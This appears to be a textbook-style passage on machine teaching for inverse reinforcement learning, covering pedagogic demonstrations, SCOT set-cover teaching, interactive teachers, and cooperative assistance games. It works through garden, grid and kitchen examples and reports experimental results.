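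### Picking examples by what the learner will conclude

Shafto and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for teaching concepts by example. If $h$ is the concept and $d$ a set of examples, the teacher picks $d$ with probability

$$P(d \mid h) = \frac{B(h \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{e} B(h \mid e)^{\alpha}}.$$

The numerator is $B^\alpha$, where $B$ is the learner's belief in the right concept after seeing the examples. The denominator is the sum of the same quantity over every set of examples $e$ the teacher could have given.

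The power $\alpha$ measures how hard the teacher tries to find the best examples. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept. At $\alpha = 1$ a set that leaves the learner twice as convinced is twice as likely to be the teacher's choice, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher settles on the best set. Shafto and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for all their results. They argue that always choosing the single best set is risky, since it depends on knowing exactly what the learner already believes. (In their full model the learner also expects to be taught, but a literal learner is enough to understand the teacher's side.)

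The formula explains why 2, 18, 202 is a better lesson in even numbers than 2, 2, 2. Suppose the learner considers only two concepts, "even numbers up to 1,000" and "the number 2", finds them equally likely, and takes the examples to be random draws from the concept. There are 500 even numbers in that range, so the sequence 2, 2, 2 has probability $1/500^3$ under the first concept and 1 under the second. After 2, 2, 2, the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of about one in 125 million. After 2, 18, 202, the learner is certain of it. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ therefore prefers 2, 18, 202 to 2, 2, 2 by about 125 million to one.

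The best examples depend on which other concepts the learner might be considering. If "numbers ending in 2 or 8" is also a candidate, the sequence 2, 18, 202 teaches poorly. Only 200 numbers fit this narrower concept, compared with 500 for the intended one, so random draws from it would produce the sequence $(500/200)^3 \approx 16$ times as often, and the learner would favor the wrong concept by about 16 to 1. Replacing 18 with 14 rules out the narrower concept.

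People seem to teach with examples that rule out many alternatives. Shafto and colleagues had 18 students teach the position of a rectangle on a board by marking two points, which the computer then labelled as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, the corners' share of the inside points was 87%, compared with the 50% expected from random placement. Of the outside points, 97% fell in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Points in the corners and just outside the edge rule out the most alternative rectangles. No learner was present, so this is evidence about how people think they should teach rather than how they respond to a pupil.

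### The teacher in the garden

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues apply the same rule to demonstrations. The set of examples $d$ becomes a demonstration and the concept $h$ becomes a reward function $R$:

$$P_{\text{show}}(d \mid R) = \frac{B(R \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{e} B(R \mid e)^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $B$ is the belief that a literal learner reaches by Bayesian IRL. To compute it, the teacher has to imagine how someone just doing the task would act, and then what an onlooker would conclude from each possible walk.

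In the garden, when the grass is fine, the robot's belief that it is fine will be 1 after a walk on the grass and $\tfrac13$ after a walk on the pavement. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ walks on the grass with probability $1/(1+\tfrac13) = \tfrac34$. With $\alpha = 2$ the probability is $1/(1+\tfrac19) = \tfrac{9}{10}$, and as $\alpha$ grows without bound it approaches 1. The last column of the table gives the robot's average belief, after one walk, that the grass is fine.

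| Walker, when the grass is fine | Chance of walking on the grass | Robot's average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Pedagogic, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Pedagogic, α = 2 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pedagogic, α → ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the grass is forbidden, the teacher takes the pavement whatever the value of $\alpha$, because walking on the grass would convince the robot that it was allowed. A literal walker would also have taken the pavement, so the robot still assigns a one-third probability to the grass being allowed. One walk can teach a literal learner that the grass is allowed, but even the best teacher can't teach it that the grass is forbidden any faster than an oblivious walker would.

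If the learner allows for slips, the formula can also make a teacher break a rule more often than someone who isn't teaching. In the earlier case where a literal walker crosses forbidden grass 12% of the time, the robot gives the prohibition a probability of 0.19 after a walk on the grass and 0.64 after a walk on the pavement. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ chooses in proportion to these numbers and so walks on the forbidden grass 23% of the time, nearly twice as often as the literal walker. This happens because the teacher's choice depends only on what the learner will believe, and not on how bad the walk itself is. Ho and colleagues partly deal with this by leaving out any trajectory that is too long or that someone doing the task would almost never produce. This excludes absurd lessons, but the teacher still doesn't weigh the value of a lesson against the drawbacks of the walk.

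### Showing and doing in the laboratory

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments, each with 60 people split between a Do condition and a Show condition. In the first experiment, the grid had three possible goals, and people in both conditions learned where the reward was. People in the Do condition earned a bonus for reaching it. In the Show condition, a partner who didn't know where the reward was would see each person's moves and then do the task, and the person's bonus depended on how well the partner did.

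Suppose a walker's goal is up and to the right, and another possible goal is in the lower right corner. The walker can go right and then up, or up and then right, and both routes are equally short. The model predicts that a teacher will prefer to go up first, because someone heading for the lower right corner would also start by going right. The order matters even though both routes end at the goal, because the imagined walker makes mistakes. Someone heading for the lower right corner is more likely to reach the upper goal by mistake after starting right than after starting up, so going right first is slightly weaker evidence of where the walker meant to go.

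On the three trials where the model predicted a difference, Ho and colleagues found that people took the revealing route an average of 1.82 times in the Show condition and 1.05 times in the Do condition. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. The model predicted no difference for the lower right goal, but the Show group swerved more often on the way there, changing direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the Do group. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal a direct diagonal line, which the grid doesn't allow. They noticed this pattern only after looking at the paths, so it's weaker evidence than the result they had predicted. It does suggest that people demonstrate in ways the model leaves out.

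The second experiment used the grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles. People first practised on all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours. Then the Do group crossed the grid for points, while the Show group crossed it for points plus whatever a partner would earn on a different grid after watching them. Two people had missing data, which left 58.

The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered over several kinds of safe tile, went back and forth where two safe colours met, and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. A white tile is always safe, so stepping on one teaches the partner nothing. The Show group revisited an average of 1.38 tiles per round, against 0.10 in the Do group. They also spread their visits more evenly over the colours, with an entropy of 0.50 against 0.39 (entropy is zero when all the visits are to one colour). Once they had stepped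 on a coloured tile, 87% of their visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% in the Do group. The last two differences are small but statistically significant.

To check whether the Show group was simply more erratic, Ho and colleagues fitted both models to both groups. Ordinary planning described the Do group better and the teaching model described the Show group better, even when they allowed any amount of noise in the ordinary planning model.

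Ho and colleagues then gave the human trajectories to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for the reward weights under which the observed behaviour is most probable. It came closer to the true rewards when it learned from the Show group. This is the most useful result for engineers, because the algorithm was a literal learner, which doesn't account for demonstrations being meant to teach. However, the researchers had constrained it so that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. Without that restriction, a literal learner might infer from someone's loops over safe orange tiles that orange has a positive reward.

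### When a lesson costs something

Demonstrators in these experiments gave up almost nothing by teaching. They didn't lose points for extra steps, and the two groups in the second experiment earned about the same total reward. A real teacher often has to give something up, such as time or ingredients. In the later *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe a demonstrator whose plans account for how each action changes both the world and the observer's beliefs. The demonstrator's objective adds the ordinary task reward to a reward for bringing those beliefs closer to the truth. Such a teacher would weigh the damage to forbidden grass against the value of the lesson.

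When they applied this model to the coloured tiles, pure task planning adequately explained the Do group's behaviour, but the evidence against it was overwhelming for the Show group. They also showed 464 of the recorded walks to new people and asked them which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for walks from the Show group. This result adds evidence from human pupils to the earlier evidence from teachers' behaviour and from algorithms.

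In a further experiment with 80 people, showing a partner how the game worked could mean giving up points. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the player two squares instead of one, so the player could leap over a red tile. Strong jumpers did this three times in four, and weak ones once in four. People in the Show condition won 50 points if their partner could tell whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and lost 50 if not.

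A risky jump can be a good lesson even when it fails. Suppose that jumping over a red tile saves five steps. The jump is worth it if the jumpers are strong, since the expected damage is then 2.5 points, but not if they are weak, since it is then 7.5. So a player who jumps and lands on red still reveals that they expected the jump to work. An observer who only counted successes and failures would instead take the accident as evidence that the jumpers were weak.

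People in the Show condition jumped more often, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high as in the Do condition. A teacher who thinks the observer only counts outcomes would jump more but would have no reason to take extra risks, so people seem to rely on their observers to reason about intentions. Among 320 new observers, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled when they watched someone in the Show condition. The two conditions were not perfectly distinct, since the model with two kinds of goal also described the Do group somewhat better than plain task planning did, but the improvement was much larger for the Show group.

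### The smallest set of demonstrations

In *machine teaching*, the teacher knows the goal and the learning algorithm, and looks for the smallest set of examples that will make the algorithm reach the goal. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) applies this to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The teacher in the paper always follows the best policy, so it can choose only where a demonstration starts and, when several actions are equally good, which of them to show.

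They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state, such as "grass" or "pavement", and $w$ lists how good or bad each feature is. The value of a course of action is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the discounted number of times that each feature turns up. If the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$ when action $b$ was available, the learner can conclude that

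$$w \cdot \big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0.$$

Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half with a flat boundary through the origin and keeps the half that contains the true weights. The learner's uncertainty is the volume that remains after all the cuts. Cakmak and Lopes estimated this volume by drawing weights at random and counting how many satisfied every inequality. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that shrinks the volume the most.

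The chosen demonstrations tended to start where two options were nearly tied. In one task, dark terrain carried a larger penalty than light terrain, and the algorithm started the robot where a long light path was only slightly better than a short dark one. Demonstrations with random starting points also followed the best policy, but the learner needed about 16 times as many to do as well in two of the four tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

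Human teachers did much worse than the algorithm. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to choose starting points in the same tasks, and the computer filled in the best path from each. Only 5 of the 40 people who had no special guidance chose an optimal set. The other 40 received brief guidance to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives are also good options, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. The guidance reduced average uncertainty in all four tasks, but the reduction was statistically significant in only one, and the results were still far from the optimum. Some people assumed that the longest path was the most informative.

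This fits Ho and colleagues' results better than it may seem to. People who are trying to teach give better demonstrations than people who aren't, but they don't work out the best possible lesson. Choosing a starting point may also be a less natural way to teach than walking a revealing route.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in the volume method. First, it has no principled stopping point, because a small remaining volume doesn't guarantee that the learner will behave well. Second, if the teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities point in opposite directions and together form an equation. The weights that satisfy an equation form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm measures zero uncertainty and stops, even if it has shown the learner nothing about half of the grid.

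Their alternative is to aim for the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all reward functions under which the teacher's policy is optimal. Since no set of demonstrations of that policy can narrow the reward down any further, the teacher's job is finished once the learner knows every inequality that bounds this set. (A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, so Brown and Niekum assume that the learner won't settle on it when it has another option.)

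One example is a grid of two rows and three columns, with the goal in the upper left corner and a grey cell next to it. From the upper right corner, the teacher can pass through the grey cell or go round it, which takes two more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, going round is better only if the grey cell is at least $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 = 2.539$ times as bad as a white one. If the teacher goes round, the demonstration therefore shows that grey is at least that much worse than white, and that white cells aren't worth lingering on. Those two facts describe the whole class. A demonstration from a poorly chosen start leaves open the possibility that grey and white are equally bad.

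### Teaching as a covering problem

Finding the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations is now an example of *set cover*, a standard problem in computer science in which each available set covers some items on a list and the aim is to cover them all with as few sets as possible. For example, suppose the walker is heading for the front door in a larger garden. The learner knows that the walker loses 1 point for each extra metre, but not that crossing the grass loses 10 points and crossing the flower bed loses 15. (We ignore discounting.) The walker could start from any of five places.

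| Start | What the walker does | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Porch | Takes the only path | Nothing |
| Gate | Goes 3 metres out of the way to avoid the grass | Grass costs at least 3 |
| Road | Goes 8 metres out of the way to avoid the grass | Grass costs at least 8 |
| Shed | Crosses the grass, though a path 12 metres longer and an equally short way through the flower bed were available | Grass costs at most 12, and the flower bed costs at least as much as the grass |
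| Bench | Crosses the grass instead of an equally short way through the flower bed | The flower bed costs at least as much as the grass |

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first computes the best policy and the feature counts for every action. From these it lists every inequality the policy implies, then uses linear programming to delete any that follow from the others. In the garden, the algorithm deletes "at least 3" because it follows from "at least 8". Three inequalities remain: the penalty for grass is at least 8, the penalty for grass is at most 12, and the penalty for the flower bed is at least as large as the penalty for grass.

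The algorithm then works out which of the three each walk would cover and repeatedly picks the walk that covers the most new ones. It first picks the walk from the shed, which covers two, then the walk from the road, which covers the third, and stops. A teacher who picked starting points at random might spend several walks on the porch and the gate.

Always picking the walk that covers the most remaining constraints doesn't guarantee the smallest set. With six constraints, the algorithm might start with a walk that covers four and then need two more for the rest, when two walks covering three each would have been enough. Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, which is the standard figure for how much a fixed number of greedy picks will cover compared with the best possible picks. But the number of demonstrations needed to cover all the constraints can exceed the minimum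 by a factor that grows with the logarithm of their number. There is probably no fast exact method. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard even for a simpler learner that copies actions without inferring a reward, and gives an approximation whose factor is logarithmic in the number of actions.

Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with the volume method on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state and action.

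| Method | Demonstrations | Wrong actions by the learner | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

SCOT cut computing time by a factor of about 10,000 compared with the slower version of the volume method. But it used more demonstrations, because the volume method had stopped before the learner knew enough.

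SCOT also serves as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum compared it with several strategies for asking an expert what to do. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random. Asking about the state where the learner stood to lose the most did nearly as well as SCOT's sequence. A learner that asks the right questions can therefore do without a good teacher, at least on small grids.

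SCOT needs the true weights before it can start, so a teacher who could run it could instead just give the weights to the learner. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) answers that the true reward is often hard to define, or that the teacher knows it only implicitly. That is a good reason to use demonstrations, but it also means nobody can run SCOT on such a reward. The algorithm's general lesson, to start where the choice is close, may be more useful to these teachers than the algorithm itself. SCOT is easier to apply when a robot teaches a person, since the robot has its weights written down and the person can't load them. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same equivalence classes for this purpose. For instance, a robot vacuum might show how far it will detour to keep clear of the furniture.

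SCOT's guarantees also depend on demonstrations without errors, since one careless step would add a false inequality.

### Following the learner's progress

SCOT plans the whole lesson in advance. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) designed teachers that instead adapt to what the learner can and can't yet do. A driving instructor does the same when a pupil can change lanes but can't park, and spends the next hour on parking.

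Their learner uses a step-by-step version of maximum causal entropy IRL. After each demonstration, it compares how often each feature turned up there with how often it would turn up if the learner itself started from the same place. It then raises the weights of the features that it would have visited too little and lowers those of the features that it would have visited too much. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the update is

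$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\big(\mu^{\text{demo}} - \mu^{\text{learner}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A teacher who knows this rule and the current weights can predict the effect of every possible demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues' "omniscient" teacher picks the one that will bring the weights closest to the target.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that this teacher needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ to bring the learner's total reward within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's. Each tenfold reduction in the error therefore takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. The proof requires the available demonstrations to be varied enough to push the weights in roughly the right direction at every stage. They also warn that a learner that a helpful teacher can steer this quickly is probably easy for a malicious one to mislead.

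Real teachers can't read the learner's weights, so Kamalaruban and colleagues also built a "blackbox" teacher that relies on tests. After every five demonstrations, it has the learner drive from each starting point several times. The teacher then demonstrates the situation in which the learner's reward differs most from its own.

The tests took place in a driving simulator with eight kinds of road, some with stones, grass, pedestrians or a carpool lane. The learner had already practised on four of them and could avoid cars and stones. Most of the blackbox teacher's demonstrations covered grass, pedestrians and the carpool lane, which the learner didn't yet know about. Both adaptive teachers brought the learner to the target faster than random demonstrations did. On the road with the carpool lane, the blackbox teacher even did better than the omniscient one on reward, because it aims directly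 at the largest loss of reward instead of at the weights.

Adapting to the learner can also backfire. In another test, the teacher preferred the carpool lane unless police were present, when using it carried a large penalty. One learner scored each feature separately and added up the scores, so it couldn't represent a penalty that applied only to the combination. The blackbox teacher wrongly assumed that the learner could be taught to correct any error. It kept demonstrating the road with both features, where the learner's error was largest, but the learner made no progress. Overall, this learner did worse than one with a random teacher, which at least covered the other roads. The problem went away when the learner could represent combinations of features.

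### What no choice of demonstrations can settle

After the best possible lesson in the larger garden, the learner knows that the penalty for crossing the grass is between 8 and 12 points. The true penalty is 10, but another walk wouldn't narrow the range, because none of the five starting points offers a detour of between 8 and 12 metres. The learner will choose the best route from every starting point in this garden, but it would have to guess in a garden where the detour is 10.5 metres.

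The same limit applies to a teacher who is free to swerve and loop. Suppose two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, lead someone who is just doing the task to behave identically in every available environment. Each demonstration is then as probable under $R_1$ as under $R_2$, so the ratio of a literal learner's belief in $R_1$ to its belief in $R_2$ always equals the ratio of the two priors. In the formula for showing, this ratio appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A teacher of $R_1$ therefore chooses each demonstration with the same probability as a teacher of $R_2$, and even a learner that knows it is being taught can't use the demonstrations to tell the two reward functions apart.

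Good teaching removes only the uncertainty that comes from seeing too few situations, or the wrong ones. In the two-state world of the previous section, for example, no lesson could show whether the agent likes being in B or arriving there.

A teacher who wants to settle more about the reward needs other environments or another kind of evidence. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT so that the teacher also chooses the environments. The teacher first picks the environments that add the most new constraints, and then picks the informative feedback within them that uses the least of its budget. Learners taught this way had lower losses in new environments than learners whose teacher spread the same feedback budget uniformly.

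Larian and colleagues also compare demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, such as asking a person which of two trajectories is better. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, because one demonstration shows that the chosen trajectory is better than many alternatives, while a comparison shows only that it is better than one. With unlimited feedback, the order reversed, and comparisons left the least ambiguity about the reward.

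In the garden example, a demonstration can show only what the walker would do, but a comparison can involve two walks that the walker would never take. The teacher could compare crossing the grass with taking the 8-metre detour and then pacing back and forth for another 2.5 metres. If crossing the grass is better, it loses fewer than 10.5 points, and the learner knows what to do in the next garden. A robot too wide for the pavement can also learn from comparisons which of its remaining routes is least bad. However, Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward.

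A teacher and learner could get around the limit by agreeing on a code. The walker might circle the lamp post once for every point lost by crossing the grass, so a learner that counted ten circles would know the penalty was exactly ten points. But the learner would then be reading a message, and a learner that knew only how people choose their routes could not understand it.

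## Teaching as a cooperative game

The showing formula assumes that the teacher cares what the robot believes, even if the robot never acts on those beliefs. In an assistance game, the teacher cares only about the outcome, and the robot is a second player whose actions help determine it. Teaching is then worth some effort if it leads the robot to act better.

### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game between a human and a robot. Each has a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both do. A parameter $\theta$ stands for what the human wants, and each step earns a reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. $\theta$ and the starting state come from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did.

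Both players receive the same reward. The objective is to find the pair of policies, $\pi_H$ for the human and $\pi_R$ for the robot, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

The human's policy can depend on $\theta$. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far.

In the game, the robot and the human share a reward, so the robot does well when the human gets coffee. A robot that instead adopted the reward function it inferred from watching people drink coffee on weekday mornings might try to get coffee for itself.

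The players get no reward for teaching or learning itself, so they teach and learn only when that helps them earn more reward. Suppose the robot will later cross a garden just like the walker's. The pavement is always allowed and no longer than the grass, so the robot can get the highest possible reward by taking the pavement, even if it knows nothing about the grass. A teacher who follows the showing formula would still favour the grass when it is allowed. In the game, the walker has no reason to favour either route unless the robot's next garden has a short cut across the grass.

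### What the robot has to remember

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can choose its best action using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, without remembering the rest of the game's history. In the garden, it can forget how many walks it has seen and keep a single number, the probability that the grass is fine.

Their proof turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single agent can't see the whole state and has to act on its beliefs about it. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human follows the part that applies. The coordinator sees the resulting action and updates the belief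 about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule.

The hidden state of this POMDP is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. The coordinator can plan using only the current state and belief, because any future plan has the same expected reward after two histories that end in the same state with the same belief.

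Assistance games are much easier to solve than most team problems because the human has a single piece of private information, which never changes. If both players kept making private observations, the coordinator would also have to consider everything each of them might have seen, and the possibilities would multiply at every step. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time.

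The solution to the POMDP is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a real robot can't count on such an agreement, because nobody can program the human to follow it. The robot may interpret the human's actions using one set of conventions while the human follows another.

### Paperclips and staples

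A two-move example shows why a human might depart from expert behaviour. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

The robot learns nothing more after the human's move, so its best choice is to act as though $\theta$ were the mean of its belief. For instance, if it knew only that $\theta$ was below $\tfrac13$, it would act as though $\theta$ were $\tfrac16$.

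Someone working alone would make two paperclips if $\theta$ is above a half and two staples if it is below. Making one of each is always worth exactly 1, which is never better than the best alternative and equals it only when $\theta$ is exactly a half. A robot that expects this behaviour will respond to two staples with 90 staples, and to one of each with 50 of each. The human can therefore choose between three totals:

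| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

Making one of each is the best first move when $\theta$ is between $41/92 \approx 0.446$ and $51/92 \approx 0.554$, because its total of 51 then exceeds both of the other totals. At $\theta = 0.49$, the human gives up 0.02 points by making one of each instead of two staples, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

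If the robot works out that the human will do this, it still responds in the same way. It now infers from two staples that $\theta$ is below $41/92$, and 90 staples are still its best reply. Each player's policy is therefore the best response to the other's.

The example proves that in some games, the human's best response to a robot running IRL is not the expert behaviour that IRL assumes. The human has an incentive to violate this assumption because the robot relies on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly rather than ones that do the task as well as possible.

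In this game, teaching helps only when $\theta$ falls in a range that comes up 11% of the time, and it never adds more than 5 points. It raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3, so the theorem doesn't establish that expert demonstrations are much worse.

The human also compares the points gained by teaching the robot with the points given up to do so. At $\theta = 0.445$, the robot would score only 0.05 points more by making 50 of each. The human would have to give up 0.11 points to convey this, and so makes two staples.

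### A teacher that anticipates the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which teaching made a larger difference. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts again from a random position and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each measuring how close a tile is to a certain point on the map. The robot infers the weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

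The expert demonstrator goes straight to the tile with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where that tile is but little else. The teaching demonstrator instead chooses the trajectory $d$ that maximises

$$\phi(d) \cdot \theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(d) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(d)$ lists how much of each feature the trajectory collects. The other list, $\phi_\theta$, is the average that the robot would expect from somebody with weights $\theta$. The robot's algorithm looks for weights that match the feature counts it has seen, so a trajectory close to this average leads it towards the right weights. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up for the sake of a better match. On a map with two areas of high reward, this teacher visits both.

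The researchers tested 500 random sets of weights, with three features and again with ten. After watching the teacher, the robot lost significantly less reward and estimated the weights more accurately. The gain in accuracy was larger with three features, which suggests that three are easier to teach.

The amount of noise the robot expected in the teacher's behaviour also mattered, and teaching worked best when it expected a moderate amount. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, it finds that many different weights would lead to the same route, so the teacher has no way to show it which weights are right.

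The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm with an exact model of how the robot learned. The results therefore show how much a well-informed teacher could help, rather than how people teach.

### Making the game small enough to solve

The game is still hard to solve after the reduction to a POMDP, because the coordinator has too many rules to choose from. A rule specifies a human action for every possible value of $\theta$. With $|A_H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ possible values, there are $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, and the coordinator can pair each with any robot action.

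Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid going through all the rules. They use a cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare ingredients at the same time and earn 1 point if they complete the human's chosen recipe. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, including doing nothing. With six possible recipes, the human has $3^6 = 729$ rules and the coordinator has $729 \times 3 = 2{,}187$ choices at every step.

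The algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates a step, it has already worked out how the robot would respond later to each human action. Because the human knows $\theta$, the algorithm can find the human's best action for each $\theta$ separately. For six recipes, it compares three actions six times instead of examining 729 rules.

Let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the robot takes action $a_R$ now and, after seeing the human take action $a_H$, continues with the plan $v(a_H)$. If $s$ includes both the state of the kitchen and the human's recipe, the value of the plan is

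$$V_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)\, V_{v(a_H)}(s').$$

This is the usual Bellman equation with a maximum over the human's actions inside it. Malik and colleagues prove that the method still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$.

| Recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
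| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues built the same idea into approximate planning algorithms, which could then handle six or seven ingredients, still a very small problem. The modified method avoids listing the human's rules, but the robot must still plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold, which is hard in any large POMDP.

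The same change lets the algorithm model a human who makes mistakes. Because the algorithm has the human's Q-values at every step, it can replace the maximum with the Boltzmann rule or any other rule that depends on those values.

### Each player reasons about the other

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already put an imperfect human into the game. They borrowed from Shafto and colleagues' theory of teaching, but changed the human's motive. Their human wants the team to succeed and informs the robot only as far as that helps. If the robot holds belief $b$ and is about to take action $a_R$, the human chooses action $a_H$ with probability

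$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\{Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)/\tau\}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, but the Q-value now depends on the robot's belief, because it includes what the robot will do once it has seen $a_H$. The robot uses the same rule to interpret the action:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

The two equations depend on each other, because the value of an action to the human depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on when the human would choose it. A solution is a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*, in which the human's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent. "Pragmatic" comes from the study of language. Someone who hears "I ate some of the biscuits" concludes that some are left, because a helpful speaker who had eaten them all would have said so. A *pragmatic learner*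 likewise assumes that the teacher is pedagogic and considers what else the teacher could have done.

In the garden, such a learner can quickly learn that the grass is forbidden, which no teacher could get a literal learner to do. A pedagogic walker with $\alpha = 1$ takes the pavement only a quarter of the time when the grass is fine. After one walk on the pavement, a robot that knows this gives the grass a probability of $\tfrac14/(1+\tfrac14) = \tfrac15$ of being fine, compared with $\tfrac13$ for a literal learner. If the walker always chooses the most informative route, the probability drops to zero. The walker behaves no differently when the grass is forbidden, but taking the pavement is more informative because the walker would probably have avoided it if the grass had been fine.

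Fisac and colleagues give a similar example in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, which needs no spinach, but the robot starts by believing that they are making salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A literal robot doesn't realize that the human wants soup, and the meal goes wrong. After the same human actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

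An experiment with four recipes compared two teams. One had a literal robot and a human who acted as if the robot had nothing to learn, and the other had a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human. The table shows how often each team made the right meal.

| Human's temperature | Literal team | Pragmatic-pedagogic team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 (no mistakes) | 71% | 100% |

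The better team did well even with a slightly error-prone human, but this comparison changes both players at once. Malik and colleagues ran an experiment that gives an idea of how much depends on the human. When the simulated human behaved pedagogically, the team succeeded more than 90% of the time, with or without random mistakes by the human. When the human acted as if working alone, success fell to about 70% without mistakes and about 40% with them.

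Malik and colleagues also tested the game with 12 people, who cooked with a virtual robot for two steps at a time. With two to four recipes to choose from, the robot trained for the game did about as well as one that used IRL. With five recipes, it did significantly better. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. But the researchers had told them which robot expected to be taught, which may have influenced their ratings, and ten of the participants had a technical background. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

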